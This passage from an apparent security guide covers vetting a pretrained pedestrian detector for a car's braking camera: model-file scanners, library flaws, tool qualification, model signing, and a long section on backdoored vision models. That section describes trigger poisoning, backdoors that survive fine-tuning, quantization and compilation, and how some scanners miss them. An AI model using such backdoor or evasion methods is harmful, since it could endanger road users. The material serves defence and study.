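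Digregorio and colleagues tested the scanners that Hugging Face runs on uploaded models. With the company's permission, they uploaded one working exploit for each of their six vulnerabilities, several weeks after the details became public. The hub labelled three of them "Unsafe" and two "Safe". Both "Safe" files were in the Skops format, which none of the scanners supported, so the hub had labelled them without checking them. The sixth never got a label because one scanner didn't finish. The hub also labelled two harmless Keras models "Unsafe" because they contained a kind of layer that can hold code. One scanner classified the same malicious pickle file differently depending on its extension, so the supplier identifies a file's format from its contents before scanning it.

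Other detectors, such as SafePickle, learn from examples which patterns of pickle instructions indicate an attack, so they don't depend on a fixed list of functions. They can still miss attacks and raise false alarms. Before relying on such a detector, the supplier should measure how often it flags harmless object-detection models, because the YOLO files behaved so differently in the PickleBall test.

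### Check the file and its software before each load

The supplier vets a model once but loads it many times, often after a library update. A hash of the model file can't detect the update, because the file hasn't changed. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) presents a small Python tool that checks both the file and the software around it before the model is loaded.

When an engineer saves a model, Modelstamp writes a second file, called the manifest, with the model's hash and size, the Python version, the platform and the versions of selected packages. Before the next load, it compares these with the current state. It stops the load if the model file has changed, but by default it only gives a warning if a package has changed, so a supplier that wants a strict check has to change that setting.

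In each of 14 tests, Dhekne saved a model in one software environment and checked it in another. In ten of them, a package that the model depended on had changed, and Modelstamp reported the right package every time. It reported nothing in the other four, including one in which six unrelated packages had changed. In eight further tests of tampering, Modelstamp rejected four of the changes and accepted the other four, as its design predicts. For example, it accepted a new model with a new unsigned manifest, and an old, validly authenticated model and manifest that someone had put back. These tests show that the tool works as specified, but they don't measure how often it would catch an attacker.

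Checking a 100 MiB file took about a third of a second and a 1 GiB file 3.3 seconds, which is fast enough for the camera's 100 MB model. Modelstamp's coverage is more of a problem, because the nine packages it tracks include scikit-learn and NumPy but not PyTorch, and it does not record graphics drivers. For a PyTorch detector, the supplier would have to extend the tool or record the PyTorch and driver versions itself. Modelstamp's checks also depend on the model having been trustworthy when it was first saved, so the tool belongs after the intake procedure and cannot replace it.

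### Libraries around the model

Four pieces of outside software handle the camera's detector or its images, and a flaw matters differently in each.

The training framework runs on the supplier's workstations and servers, not in the car. Suppliers like to freeze its version so that they can repeat a training run years later, but a frozen version receives no security fixes. Digregorio and colleagues found that Keras versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer releases, even after the critical fixes came out, a sign that some users stay on old versions. A supplier can keep the old version on a machine without network access to reproduce old results, and use a current version to open anything new.

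An image decoder turns compressed files such as JPEGs into pixels. In September 2023, Google fixed a flaw in libwebp, a decoder for the WebP format, that attackers were already exploiting (CVE-2023-4863). Many programs, including Pillow, an imaging library common in training code, carried their own copy of libwebp, so updating one copy did not fix the others. In the car, the detector normally receives raw pixels from the sensor, so an attacker can't deliver a malformed image file by holding a picture up to the camera. The training servers are more exposed because they may decode millions of files from test cars, contractors and public datasets.

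The accelerator driver passes work from the runtime to the chip and often runs with the operating system's highest privileges. In October 2023, Arm warned that attackers might already be exploiting a flaw in the drivers for its Mali graphics processors (CVE-2023-4211). The flaw let an ordinary program access memory that the system had released. Such a flaw is a greater concern if the detector shares a graphics processor with the entertainment system than if it is the only program using the camera's accelerator.

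#### A vulnerability in an inference runtime

The camera's runtime library is an inference runtime. TensorFlow Lite, another inference runtime for phones and embedded devices, had a flaw in how it loads models (CVE-2020-15211). Its model files refer to arrays by number, with a special value for an omitted optional input. The runtime accepted that value even for required inputs and outputs, so a crafted model could make it read or write memory just outside the intended area. Google fixed the flaw in September 2020, in version 2.3.1 and in updates to four older series.

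If the camera used an unpatched version, a crafted model could disrupt automatic emergency braking by crashing the runtime. The detector would then stop reporting pedestrians until the runtime restarted. A well-designed braking system detects the loss of reports, turns itself off and warns the driver. A more capable attacker might try to corrupt the list of detected objects instead, although this flaw gave only very limited control over what the runtime wrote and where.

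The attacker would first have to get the crafted model into the camera. A malformed file from the hub would probably not reach it, because the supplier fine-tunes the model and then generates a new file with its own compiler. A compromised build server or a stolen signing key is a more likely route, but either would let an attacker do more harm than this flaw allows. The supplier should still patch the runtime, since a parser that handles malformed files safely also protects the camera from accidental corruption.

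### Evidence for third-party software in safety functions

A library used for emergency braking needs evidence that it is safe for that use, even if it has no known vulnerabilities. ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest, and requires evidence that matches the grade. To qualify an existing software component, the supplier needs a specification of what it does, tests against that specification, a list of known faults, and a description of how it behaves when it receives wrong input or runs out of resources. The evidence applies to a particular version and use.

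Open-source libraries rarely come with such a specification. The supplier can write one and test the library against it, or buy a runtime from a vendor that already has the evidence. It can also keep the library out of the safety function, for instance by giving it its own memory and limiting its processing time so that its failure can't disturb the braking software. ISO/PAS 8926, a 2024 specification, gives more guidance on existing software that wasn't developed to ISO 26262.

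The standard treats development tools separately, because a faulty tool can damage a product without being part of it. The supplier asks whether an error in the tool could introduce a safety fault or fail to detect one, and how likely its process is to catch that error. The answers give a tool confidence level (TCL):

| Could a tool error cause or hide a safety fault? | Confidence that the process catches the error | Level |
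|---|---|---|
| No | Any | TCL1 |
| Yes | High | TCL1 |
| Yes | Medium | TCL2 |
| Yes | Low | TCL3 |

TCL1 tools need no qualification. The compiler for the camera's accelerator could cause a fault, because it generates the code that runs in the car. If the supplier compares the model's outputs before and after compilation on a large and varied set of images, it can probably argue for medium confidence in detecting compiler errors, and so for TCL2. If it only checks that the compiled model runs, TCL3 is more accurate.

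For a TCL3 tool at ASIL A or B, the standard most strongly recommends relying on a record of successful use or an assessment of the vendor's development process. At ASIL C and D, it most strongly recommends validating the tool itself or using one developed under a safety standard. A record of successful use applies only to the version that was used, so the supplier cannot simply reuse the record for compiler 8.1 when it moves to 8.2.

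All of this addresses accidental faults. The latest update to a tool with years of good results may still contain malicious code, and an attacker who knows the supplier's test images could make a compromised compiler produce correct results on them. The supplier therefore puts qualified tools through the intake procedure too.

### Machine-checked proofs for 123 libraries

Tests can find crashes in a library but cannot rule them out. Formal proofs can, but writing them for real software used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem showed that Anthropic's model Claude can write such proofs for ordinary open-source code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

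Google's OSS-Fuzz service tests open-source libraries by feeding them huge numbers of varied inputs. Each test program calls a library through a particular entry point and checks for crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved for 239 of these entry points that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. The work took a few weeks.

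OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes Claude's proofs about existing software, which run to about 180 million lines. A proof checker called Rocq verifies every step, so nobody has to read the proofs, but people still have to read the statement that Claude proved and the description of the computer that it assumes. That computer has a RISC-V processor and a fixed amount of memory, and it runs a single-threaded program that loads no libraries at run time. The proofs don't cover other entry points, interactions between threads or hardware faults.

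Some of this software runs in cars. OpenNET names libexpat, an XML parser in which Claude found a buffer overflow (CVE-2026-56132), and the Linux kernel's zlib decompression code. Both are common in embedded Linux systems, including Automotive Grade Linux, which several carmakers use for their entertainment systems. Entertainment systems are quite different from a pedestrian detector, and no carmaker or supplier appears to have used the proofs as evidence for a driving model.

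A supplier that wanted to do so would have to check that it had the same version of the library, including any fix that Claude made before completing the proof, and that the camera's software called the library through an entry point that the proof covers. It would also have to check which processor the camera uses. Many vehicle chips have Arm processors, for which a compiler generates different instructions, so the proof would need redoing for the Arm version. Inference runtimes and accelerator drivers are harder to verify, since they usually run several threads and depend on the chip's behaviour.

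A safety argument also depends on which property Claude proved, because a decoder that never crashes can still return the wrong pixels. The zlib proof is stronger in this respect because it shows that the code follows the format's published specification. A similar proof for an image decoder would supply much of the evidence that ISO 26262 requires and open-source projects rarely provide.

### Accept or reject the camera's components

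The last column gives invented results for the running example.

| Check | Accept if | Reject or hold if | Result for the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | The request names a full commit identifier | It names only a branch | Accept: commit 9f3c1e7 |
| Hash and publisher | The hash matches and the publisher's own website links to the account | The hash differs or the account has no traceable owner | Accept: hash a41f…, account confirmed |
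| Format | The file holds only data, or the supplier can convert it | The model needs code that nobody has reviewed | Continue: pickle file; reviewed code for the layers |
| Scan | A scanner supports the format and a reviewer can explain every alarm | An alarm remains unexplained or no scanner supports the format | Accept: one alarm, caused by a genuine detector layer |
| Conversion | Every array of weights matches the original | An array is missing or different | Accept the safetensors file; keep the original in quarantine |
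| Isolated load | The log shows no unexplained files or connections | It shows any | Accept after review: the training library tried to check for updates |
| Training framework | The version has security support and no known flaw that outside files can reach | It has such a flaw | Reject PyTorch 2.5.1; install a supported version |
| Image decoder | Every copy has the current fixes | An old copy remains inside another package | Hold: Pillow contains an outdated libwebp |
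| Runtime library 3.4.1 | The chipmaker supplies a list of known faults and evidence for the safety function | It supplies neither | Hold: fault list missing |
| Accelerator driver | The version has current fixes and other programs in the car cannot reach it | An untrusted program shares the driver | Accept: only the detector uses the accelerator |

The supplier can start fine-tuning once it has replaced PyTorch and updated Pillow, because the converted weights are already in the registry. It should not release any camera software with runtime library 3.4.1 until the chipmaker sends the fault list.

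## Test a pretrained model for hidden behaviour

Loading the pretrained detector from the supplier's registry can no longer run untrusted code, but the detector's weights may still contain a backdoor, and no known test can rule that out. Testing finds some kinds of backdoor and retraining weakens others. For the rest, the carmaker has to limit how a wrong detection can affect the car.

### How a backdoor gets in

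An attacker who can change the training data adds the trigger to some of the images and gives those images false labels. The model then learns to associate the trigger with the false labels while also learning its real task. The contractor that labels the camera's road images could do this. The publisher of the pretrained model is in a stronger position, because it controls the whole training procedure and the supplier builds its detector from that model. Someone who obtains a finished model can also edit its weights directly.

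Let *f* be the model, *x* an ordinary image with the correct answer *y*, and τ(*x*) the same image with the trigger added. The attacker wants the answer *t* whenever the trigger is present. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, express the attacker's two aims roughly as

P[*f*(*x*) = *y*] ≥ 1 − ε₁ and P[*f*(τ(*x*)) = *t*] ≥ 1 − ε₂

where ε₁ and ε₂ are small. Ordinary test images measure only the first probability, so a high score gives no information about the second.

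*BadNets* demonstrated this in 2017 with a detector for US traffic signs that was trained to read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign if it had a sticker about the size of a Post-it note. With each of three stickers, the detector misread more than 90% of stop signs this way. Its average accuracy on ordinary images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a clean detector. But the average can hide a larger change in one class. When the sticker was a picture of a bomb, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a supplier would notice if it checked each class separately.

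### Experiments on driving models

Later experiments cover more of what a car has to perceive. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) trained traffic-sign detectors to miss any sign with a small blue square on it. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at the carmaker Changan, used mud patches and traffic cones to make lane markings disappear, shift or rotate in the model's output. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on DriveVLM, which takes camera images and a written instruction and answers in text. The trigger was graffiti on a wall combined with an instruction in Chinese instead of English.

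| Study | Trigger | Attack success | Performance on ordinary images | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* | Sticker on a stop sign | 90–94% | From 0.2 points higher to 2.9 lower | Edited images; one photograph of a real sign |
| Dunnett and colleagues | Blue square on any sign | 93–98% on edited images, 60–85% on physical signs | 1.3–6.1 points lower | Edited images; photographs of physical signs |
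| Liao and colleagues | Mud or a traffic cone | 67–95% on edited images (mud), 57% on closed roads (cones) | 0.1–3.1 points lower | Edited images; 100 photographs from closed roads |
| Wang and colleagues | Graffiti plus a change of language | 87–90% | Better on most measures | Edited images |

None of these experiments used a backdoored model to control a moving car. The success rates also fall when the trigger is a real object, because distance, angle and light change how it looks to the camera. A rate of 57% is still high enough for an attacker who can leave a cone by the road and wait for another car if the first attempt fails.

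Results differ on how much an attacker can do with poisoned data alone. Liao and colleagues succeeded on all four lane detectors by poisoning 10% of the training data and changing nothing else. Dunnett and colleagues found that earlier data-only attacks were unreliable at making signs disappear. One worked on 65% of signs with one detector and 4% with another. Their own attack is more consistent, but it also changes the training procedure. For an object detector like the camera's, a malicious publisher is therefore probably a greater danger than a malicious labelling contractor, though the lane results are a reason not to ignore the contractor.

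An attacker may do harm just by delaying a model's answers. *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that gives very long answers when a certain kind of reflection appears in an image, so the answers arrive late. A test that measures only accuracy doesn't record this delay.

### What survives fine-tuning, quantization and compilation

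The supplier changes the pretrained weights three times before they reach the car, and a backdoor can survive all three changes.

Fine-tuning weakens a backdoor but often doesn't remove it. Liao and colleagues retrained one of their lane detectors on clean images for 50 passes through the data, and the attack's success rate fell only from 74% to 64%. Dunnett and colleagues fine-tuned their detectors on 50 or 100 clean images. The disappearance attack worked on 84–98% of edited signs before fine-tuning and still worked on more than 40% afterwards in most cases. A supplier would use far more images, so this result is weak evidence about a full fine-tuning run.

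An attacker can also strengthen a backdoor before the model is fine-tuned. In *BadNets*, a backdoored US traffic-sign detector had its last layers retrained on Swedish signs, and the trigger still cut its accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%. Multiplying the weights that fed the US model's trigger-sensitive units by 20 before retraining lowered accuracy with the trigger to 45.1%, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary images to 68.3%.

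Pandey and Ye tested whether an attack on a classifier of German traffic signs, triggered by a white square, survives quantization. The attack worked on 99.4% of images at both 32 and 8 bits, and on 99.3% at 4 bits. The 8-bit result is weaker evidence because the PyTorch function they used normally converts only fully connected layers, and this network has just one, so most of its weights probably stayed at 32 bits. Their 4-bit version did round the convolutional layers. On a second classifier, for everyday objects, 4-bit rounding reduced ordinary accuracy from 90.8% to 52.7%, but the attack still worked 91% of the time.

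*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports that compilation made little difference to an ordinary backdoor. Across six image classifiers and three compilers, the backdoor worked on 97–100% of images containing the trigger after compilation.

Some backdoors appear only after one of these steps. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) describes models that behave normally at full precision and become malicious when the user rounds the weights. In a test on small images reported in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026), such an attack succeeded more than 90% of the time at 8 bits. Chen and colleagues produced the same effect with unmodified compilers by exploiting tiny differences in how the compiled model rounds its arithmetic. Four backdoor detectors found nothing unusual in the models before compilation. On ordinary images,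 the models gave the same answer before and after compilation at least 99.9% of the time, so comparing those answers would not have exposed the backdoors either.

The supplier therefore has to test both the trained model and the deployed one. It needs the trained weights because many detection methods don't work on a compiled file, and it needs the deployed model because that is what the car runs.

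### Reconstruct the trigger

If a small sticker can make a model give the same wrong answer for any image, a search may be able to find the sticker. Neural Cleanse, a well-known scanner for image classifiers, looks for the smallest change that makes the model put every image in class *k*:

minimise ‖*m* ⊙ δ‖₁ subject to *f*((1 − *m*) ⊙ *x* + *m* ⊙ δ) = *k*

Here *m* marks which pixels to change, δ holds their new values, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The scanner repeats this for every class and flags any class that needs an unusually small change. In one of the backdoored classifiers that Pandey and Ye tested, the attacker's class needed a change of size 215.6, compared with a median of 282.1. After 8-bit quantization, the scanner measured 27.9 for every class and flagged none. The search relies on gradients, which show how each pixel affects the output, and the quantized model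 no longer provided useful ones.

Trigger reconstruction has done well in tests on full-precision object detectors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a US intelligence research programme that ran competitions between scanners. The best reconstruction method scored an AUC of 0.96 in one object-detection round and 0.93 in another. AUC is the probability that a scanner rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

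The method assumes that the trigger is small and looks much the same each time, and it works best if the trigger turns one particular class into another. Attackers can design backdoors that meet none of these conditions. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the reconstruction scanner ODSCAN on 216 detectors with scene-level backdoors, in which one trigger affects every object in the image. ODSCAN found none of them, even with more than three times as many search steps.

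The same paper proposes an alternative called DistScan, which doesn't look for the trigger. A detector first produces a large number of candidate boxes and then discards the duplicates. DistScan counts how often each class appears among the candidates on clean images, and compares those proportions *P* with the proportions *R* in the training data:

JS(*P*, *R*) = ½ Σ *P* log(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *R* log(*R*/*M*), with *M* = (*P* + *R*)/2

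The result is zero if the proportions are equal, and a high value suggests that training included something else. DistScan found 94% of the 216 backdoored detectors with almost no false alarms. But the researchers chose the alarm threshold that worked best on the models they tested, so a supplier should expect worse results. On 360 further models with other attacks and architectures, the mean AUC was 0.87.

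The camera's supplier can't apply DistScan to the pretrained detector, because the publisher hasn't disclosed how many images of each class it used. The supplier could scan the fine-tuned detector against its own image counts, but would first have to train several detectors from a trusted starting point to learn what a normal value is. An attacker who controls training might also try to keep the proportions normal.

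A scanner alarm doesn't prove sabotage. Reese and colleagues found that clean training can produce "natural trojans", shortcuts that a model picks up by accident, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit some of these too, so the supplier should investigate the alarm even if it trusts the publisher.

### Examine activations, prune and retrain

*BadNets* found groups of units in its traffic-sign detector that became active only when the sticker was present. This suggests looking for such units and removing them, but the sticker was already known in that study. A supplier that has only clean images may never activate the units it is looking for.

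This probably explains some of the failures in Pandey and Ye's study. Two of their methods look for poisoned images that form a separate group in the model's activations, but the researchers ran them on clean images, which contain no such group. Neither detected a backdoor at any precision. A third method, which flags models with many units that stay idle on clean images, also failed. The researchers used standard settings and only one simple attack, so the methods might do better with careful tuning.

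Methods that learn from known backdoors have produced stronger results. In the US programme, a team at SRI trained a network on the activations of 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, and used it to correct suspicious activations while a classifier was running. According to Reese and colleagues, the attack then worked on only 7% of triggered images, and accuracy on ordinary images was at least 96%. This approach relies on new backdoors resembling the 144 in the training set, which all used patches to cause a specific wrong classification. An attacker can choose a different kind of backdoor.

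Pruning removes units or weights from a model and relies on the backdoor and the real task using different ones. In the lane detector, the two evidently share units. Liao and colleagues removed 50 of the 512 units in one layer, and the attack's success rate barely changed. Removing 400 cut the success rate to 16%, but it also cut accuracy on ordinary images from 74% to 21%, which makes the detector useless. In the SRI tests, after a simple pruning method was applied, the attack still worked on 24% of triggered images, and clean models were only 51% accurate.

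Retraining a model on clean images may never remove a backdoor, because those images don't contain the trigger and so the training doesn't penalise the model's response to it. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. A supplier that finds a backdoor should therefore discard the model rather than try to repair it.

### Compare independently sourced models

The supplier can also obtain a second detector from another publisher and compare the two. This assumes the second model doesn't have the same backdoor. Lineage tests on the trained weights help show that the models have different parent models, but even unrelated models may have been trained on the same poisoned public dataset.

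Before release, the comparison can expose a backdoor only if the test images contain the trigger. It is much more useful in the car, where both models process whatever the attacker puts in front of the camera. However, the two detectors can also give different results when there is no attack. If they differ on one frame in 1,000 and the camera takes 30 frames per second, that produces 108 false alarms an hour. The software can ignore differences that last only a frame or two, but it would then also miss an attack that brief. There seems to be no published detection rate for this method on driving models, so a supplier would have to measure it.

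### How many test frames it would take

Suppose the trigger occurs in one of every 10 million test frames, so *p* = 10⁻⁷. If the frames are independent, the probability of meeting it at least once in *N* frames is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. For a 95% chance, the supplier needs

*N* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p* ≈ 30 million frames

At 30 frames per second, a camera records that many frames in 278 hours. But neighbouring frames show almost the same scene, so they are far from independent. If the scene changes every ten seconds, the supplier needs about 83,000 hours of driving, or 4.2 million kilometres at an average of 50 km/h. If the backdoor works only 57% of the time, as the cones did, the supplier needs about 53 million independent frames. Somebody then has to notice that the detector missed a vehicle in one of those frames and recognise that this wasn't an ordinary mistake.

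Even this calculation is too optimistic for a deliberately chosen trigger, because the attacker controls *p*. The attacker can make it tiny by combining two features. If graffiti of a certain style appears in one frame in 1,000 and an instruction in Chinese accompanies one frame in 10,000, the two coincide about once in 10 million frames, provided they are unrelated. An attacker who invents a new sticker can keep *p* at zero until the day of the attack. *FIGhost* (2025) uses fluorescent ink on traffic signs for a related reason. An ordinary sticker affects every passing car, and somebody has to come back to remove it.

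Random driving gives better evidence about accidental triggers, because these appear at their natural rate. Even a rare trigger matters in a large fleet. If each of the 400,000 cars drives for an hour a day, their cameras process 43 billion frames a day, and a trigger with *p* = 10⁻⁷ appears in about 4,300 of them.

Staged tests are a better use of the supplier's time for finding deliberate triggers. Testers can place stickers, cones, mud and everyday objects on or near a vehicle, photograph the scene with and without them, and check whether the detections change. *DETOUR* (2026) used an ordinary mug as a trigger that works at different positions, sizes and viewing angles, so the tests shouldn't be limited to odd-looking patterns. Testers can't try every possible trigger, because even a sticker with a 4 × 4 grid of squares in eight colours can have about 281 trillion designs (8¹⁶), though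 a backdoor often responds to designs close to its trigger as well.

### Decide how far to trust the model

Reese and colleagues recommend combining several safeguards, since none is sufficient on its own. The carmaker and supplier have four main choices. The prices below are invented.

Training from scratch removes the publisher's weights from the supply chain. For a detector with 25 million weights, the computing is probably affordable, but the data costs more. If the supplier needs another million labelled images at €1 each, it pays €1 million and may still get a less accurate detector. More images also mean more labelling, and training from scratch does not protect against a dishonest contractor.

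Restricting the sources of pretrained models is cheaper than testing the models. The supplier accepts models only from publishers that disclose their training data, sign their files and agree to answer questions. It loses access to some of the best public models and has to spend time checking publishers. An honest publisher can still have trained on poisoned data without knowing it.

Independent sensing helps even if nobody finds the backdoor. A radar measures the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead from radio reflections, so a pattern of stickers on the tailgate doesn't hide the vehicle from it. At €50 per car, adding a radar to 400,000 cars costs €20 million. If the cars already have one, most of the cost is software and testing. Radar is less dependable for pedestrians and stationary objects, and a car that brakes on radar evidence alone will sometimes brake for nothing. Radar also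 can't read speed-limit signs, so the car would need a second source for speed limits, such as a map.

**Limiting what the model can command** means putting fixed rules in separate software. These rules might let the camera request braking but not cancel a request from the radar, and might treat a late answer as a fault. The carmaker could also limit braking on the camera's evidence alone, so that a false detection can't cause an emergency stop on a motorway. But that limit makes the car less safe when the detection is correct. From 50 km/h, a car stops in 12 metres if it brakes at 8 m/s² but needs 24 metres at 4 m/s², so it could hit a pedestrian between those distances whom only the camera detected.

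Such limits do not help when the detector misses an object. To reduce that risk, the carmaker can restrict the function to lower speeds or keep the driver responsible for watching the road. Lowering the top speed from 50 to 30 km/h cuts the energy of a collision at top speed by 64%, but customers may not want to pay for a function that switches off at 30 km/h.

If the staged tests and scans find nothing, the carmaker can reasonably keep the pretrained model for the camera and let the radar brake for vehicles that the detector misses, including one with the sticker on its tailgate. A backdoor that hides pedestrians would still be dangerous, so the carmaker should not rely on this detector alone to let the car drive unsupervised.

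## Sign the model and protect the signing keys

The supplier's tests and scans apply only to the exact files it checked. If the supplier signs those files, everyone who receives the detector can later confirm that they have the same ones. Since 2025, AI developers have had a common format for this, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Its tools run on workstations and servers, and nobody appears to have published results from a vehicle programme. The ECU in the car will usually check a simpler signature on the deployed model, using a key that must stay secure for as long as the car is on the road.

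### From a folder of files to a signature

OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, is an industry body for the security of open-source software. In its format, as Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (2025), one signature covers all the files that belong to a model. The folder for trained model 4.2 might contain these files, with invented names and shortened hashes:

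| File | Contents | SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|
| `model.safetensors` | Weights | c66b… |
| `config.json` | Image size, colour order, range of pixel values | 18e0… |
| `labels.json` | Names of the object classes | f27a… |
| `layers.py` | Code for the detector's layers | 5d93… |

The signing tool works through five steps:

1. It hashes every file.
2. It writes a manifest, which pairs each file's path with its hash.
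3. It puts the manifest into a statement in the in-toto format, a standard way of writing claims about software.
4. It signs the statement and stores both in an envelope.
5. It adds what a verifier will need, such as a certificate, and saves everything in one file called a Sigstore bundle.

With *p*ᵢ for a file's path, *h*ᵢ for its hash and *S(M)* for the statement containing manifest *M*, the tool computes

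*M* = {(*p*₁, *h*₁), …, (*p*ₙ, *h*ₙ)} and σ = Sign(*sk*, *S(M)*)

Signing doesn't change the model's files, so the method works with any format. To verify the model, the tool first checks σ with a public key the user trusts. It then hashes the files on disk to get a new manifest *M′*, and accepts the model only if *M′* = *M*.

The official tool comes from Sigstore, an open-source signing project. With an ordinary key pair, the commands in Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) look like this for the detector:

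```
model_signing sign key front-detector-4.2 --private_key key.priv --signature detector.sig
model_signing verify key front-detector-4.2 --signature detector.sig --public_key key.pub
```

Some developers sign only the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* describes an attack through the unsigned files that accompany them, and notes that signing and verifying the entire bundle would have prevented it. The attack targeted language models, but an object detector has the same weakness. Someone who can edit its unsigned files could swap the red and blue channels in `config.json` or relabel pedestrians as traffic signs in `labels.json`.

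Signing each file separately is not enough, because users could then mix and match signed files, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out. For example, the weights from version 4.2 would pass verification alongside the labels from version 4.1, even if the class order had changed between versions.

### Change a byte, add a file, rename a file

Red Hat signed a language model, deleted its configuration file and verified it again. The tool reported "Signature mismatch". The same comparison gives these results for the detector:

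| Change | Signature on the manifest | Files compared with the manifest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Valid | Identical | Verification succeeds |
| One byte in `model.safetensors` | Valid | Hash is no longer c66b… | Mismatch |
| New file `extra.py` | Valid | One file too many | Mismatch by default |
| `labels.json` becomes `classes.json` | Valid | One file missing, one too many | Mismatch |
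| An attacker also edits the manifest to match | Invalid | Not reached | Signature check fails |

Since version 1.1.0, the error message also gives the cause of the mismatch, according to Sigstore's *Releases*. The same version added an option to ignore files that are not in the manifest. The option is convenient if a folder collects log files, but it would also make the tool accept `extra.py`, and some loaders run scripts they find next to a model. The supplier should leave the option off for any folder from which software loads code.

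Signers can also exclude files from the signature. The example in Sigstore's *model_signing* leaves out `README.md`, and the verifying tool can skip the same files automatically. The supplier should therefore check which files a publisher excluded before relying on its signature.

Rejecting a renamed file matters even when its contents haven't changed, because software finds files by name. If a model had separate settings files for day and night, an attacker could swap their names and make the detector use the wrong settings.

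An early version of the tool had a more serious fault. After a failed check, the command-line program also printed that verification had passed and returned a success status to other software. Sigstore fixed this in version 1.0.1. A supplier can guard against similar faults by keeping a deliberately altered copy of the detector and checking, after every tool update, that its release process rejects the copy.

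### What a valid signature proves

If verification succeeds, someone with access to the private key signed a statement listing the model's files, and the names and contents of those files have not changed since. This assumes that the verifier has the right public key and that nobody has broken the hash function or the signature scheme. The signature does not cover files the signer excluded.

A valid signature doesn't prove that the model is the latest version, or even the one the user wanted. Kliukovkin (2026) notes in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that an older model passes the check, as does a different model from the same signer. An attacker who controls the supplier's file server could replace version 4.2 with version 3.9, which might miss cyclists at night, and the signature would still be genuine. The verifier should also compare the model's name and version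 with the expected ones.

Signatures can protect other claims too. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), distinguishes claims about a model's integrity, provenance and properties. The supplier might sign one statement that it trained version 4.2 on dataset 7, and another that the detector found 98% of the pedestrians in a test. If either statement turns out to be false, the carmaker can tell from the signature who made it and stop trusting that signer.

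CoSAI says that signing does not guarantee a model's performance or robustness. Sharif, in a proposal for an internet standard, adds that signatures on model files do not cover the origin of the training data or the model's outputs.

### Sigstore, company certificates and bare keys

OMS supports several kinds of signing identity, and the choice depends on who must verify the model and what they can know in advance.

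| | Sigstore | Company certificate | Bare key |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier needs beforehand | The signer's account, the login provider and Sigstore's root keys | The company's root certificate | The public key |
| Lifetime of the signing key | Long enough for one model | Usually years | Until somebody replaces it |
| Who can see that a signing took place | Anyone, if the log is public | Whoever receives the signature | Whoever receives the signature |
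| Best suited to | Public models | Confidential supplier models | Cars that may be offline |

With Sigstore, a publisher does not have to guard a private key for years. The publisher logs in through a provider such as GitHub, Google or Microsoft, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a short-lived certificate that links the account to a new key. The publisher then signs the model, and Sigstore records the signing in a public transparency log. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, users can verify the model even after the certificate expires. This works because the signature bundle contains proof of the log entry, which shows that the publisher signed the model while the certificate was valid.

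Signing with an account is probably the best choice for the publisher of a pretrained detector, because thousands of strangers can verify the model without first getting a key from the publisher. But the verifier has to specify which account it expects, because anyone can open an account and use it to put a valid signature on a hostile model.

The log also helps the publisher detect signatures made without permission, but only if somebody checks it. In *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), an interview study of people who use Sigstore for ordinary software, participants liked not having to manage the lifetimes of keys and certificates, but six reported difficulties with the log's constraints.

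A tier-1 supplier may not want competitors to see how often it releases a new detector or which employee signs it. It can use certificates from its own certificate authority instead. The carmaker installs the supplier's root certificate once, and the supplier can then change its signing keys or signers without sending the carmaker a new key. A larger supplier could also run a private copy of Sigstore, which keeps the short-lived certificates and the log inside the company.

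A car in an underground car park can't contact a log or check online whether a certificate is still valid. Kliukovkin recommends keys or certificates for isolated server clusters for the same reason. A Sigstore bundle contains proof of the log entry, so a car could in principle check it offline, but it would need Sigstore's current root keys and the software to process them. Expiry dates are also a problem, because a car that has stood in a garage for two years may not have the correct date. The simplest solution is to store the carmaker's public key in the ECU and have the ECU accept only models signed with the matching private key.

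### Publishers sign, but few recipients check automatically

NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue with OMS since March 2025. One of them, DashCamNet, detects objects in dashcam images and is similar to the camera's detector. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* uses it as the example for verifying a signature. Users have to run this check themselves, and NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that it is separate from the checksum test that NVIDIA's software performs automatically.

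Users who follow the instructions also download NVIDIA's certificate from NVIDIA's own catalogue server. This has the same weakness as printing a hash beside a download. A supplier can reduce the risk by saving the certificate, confirming it with NVIDIA through another channel and reusing the saved copy.

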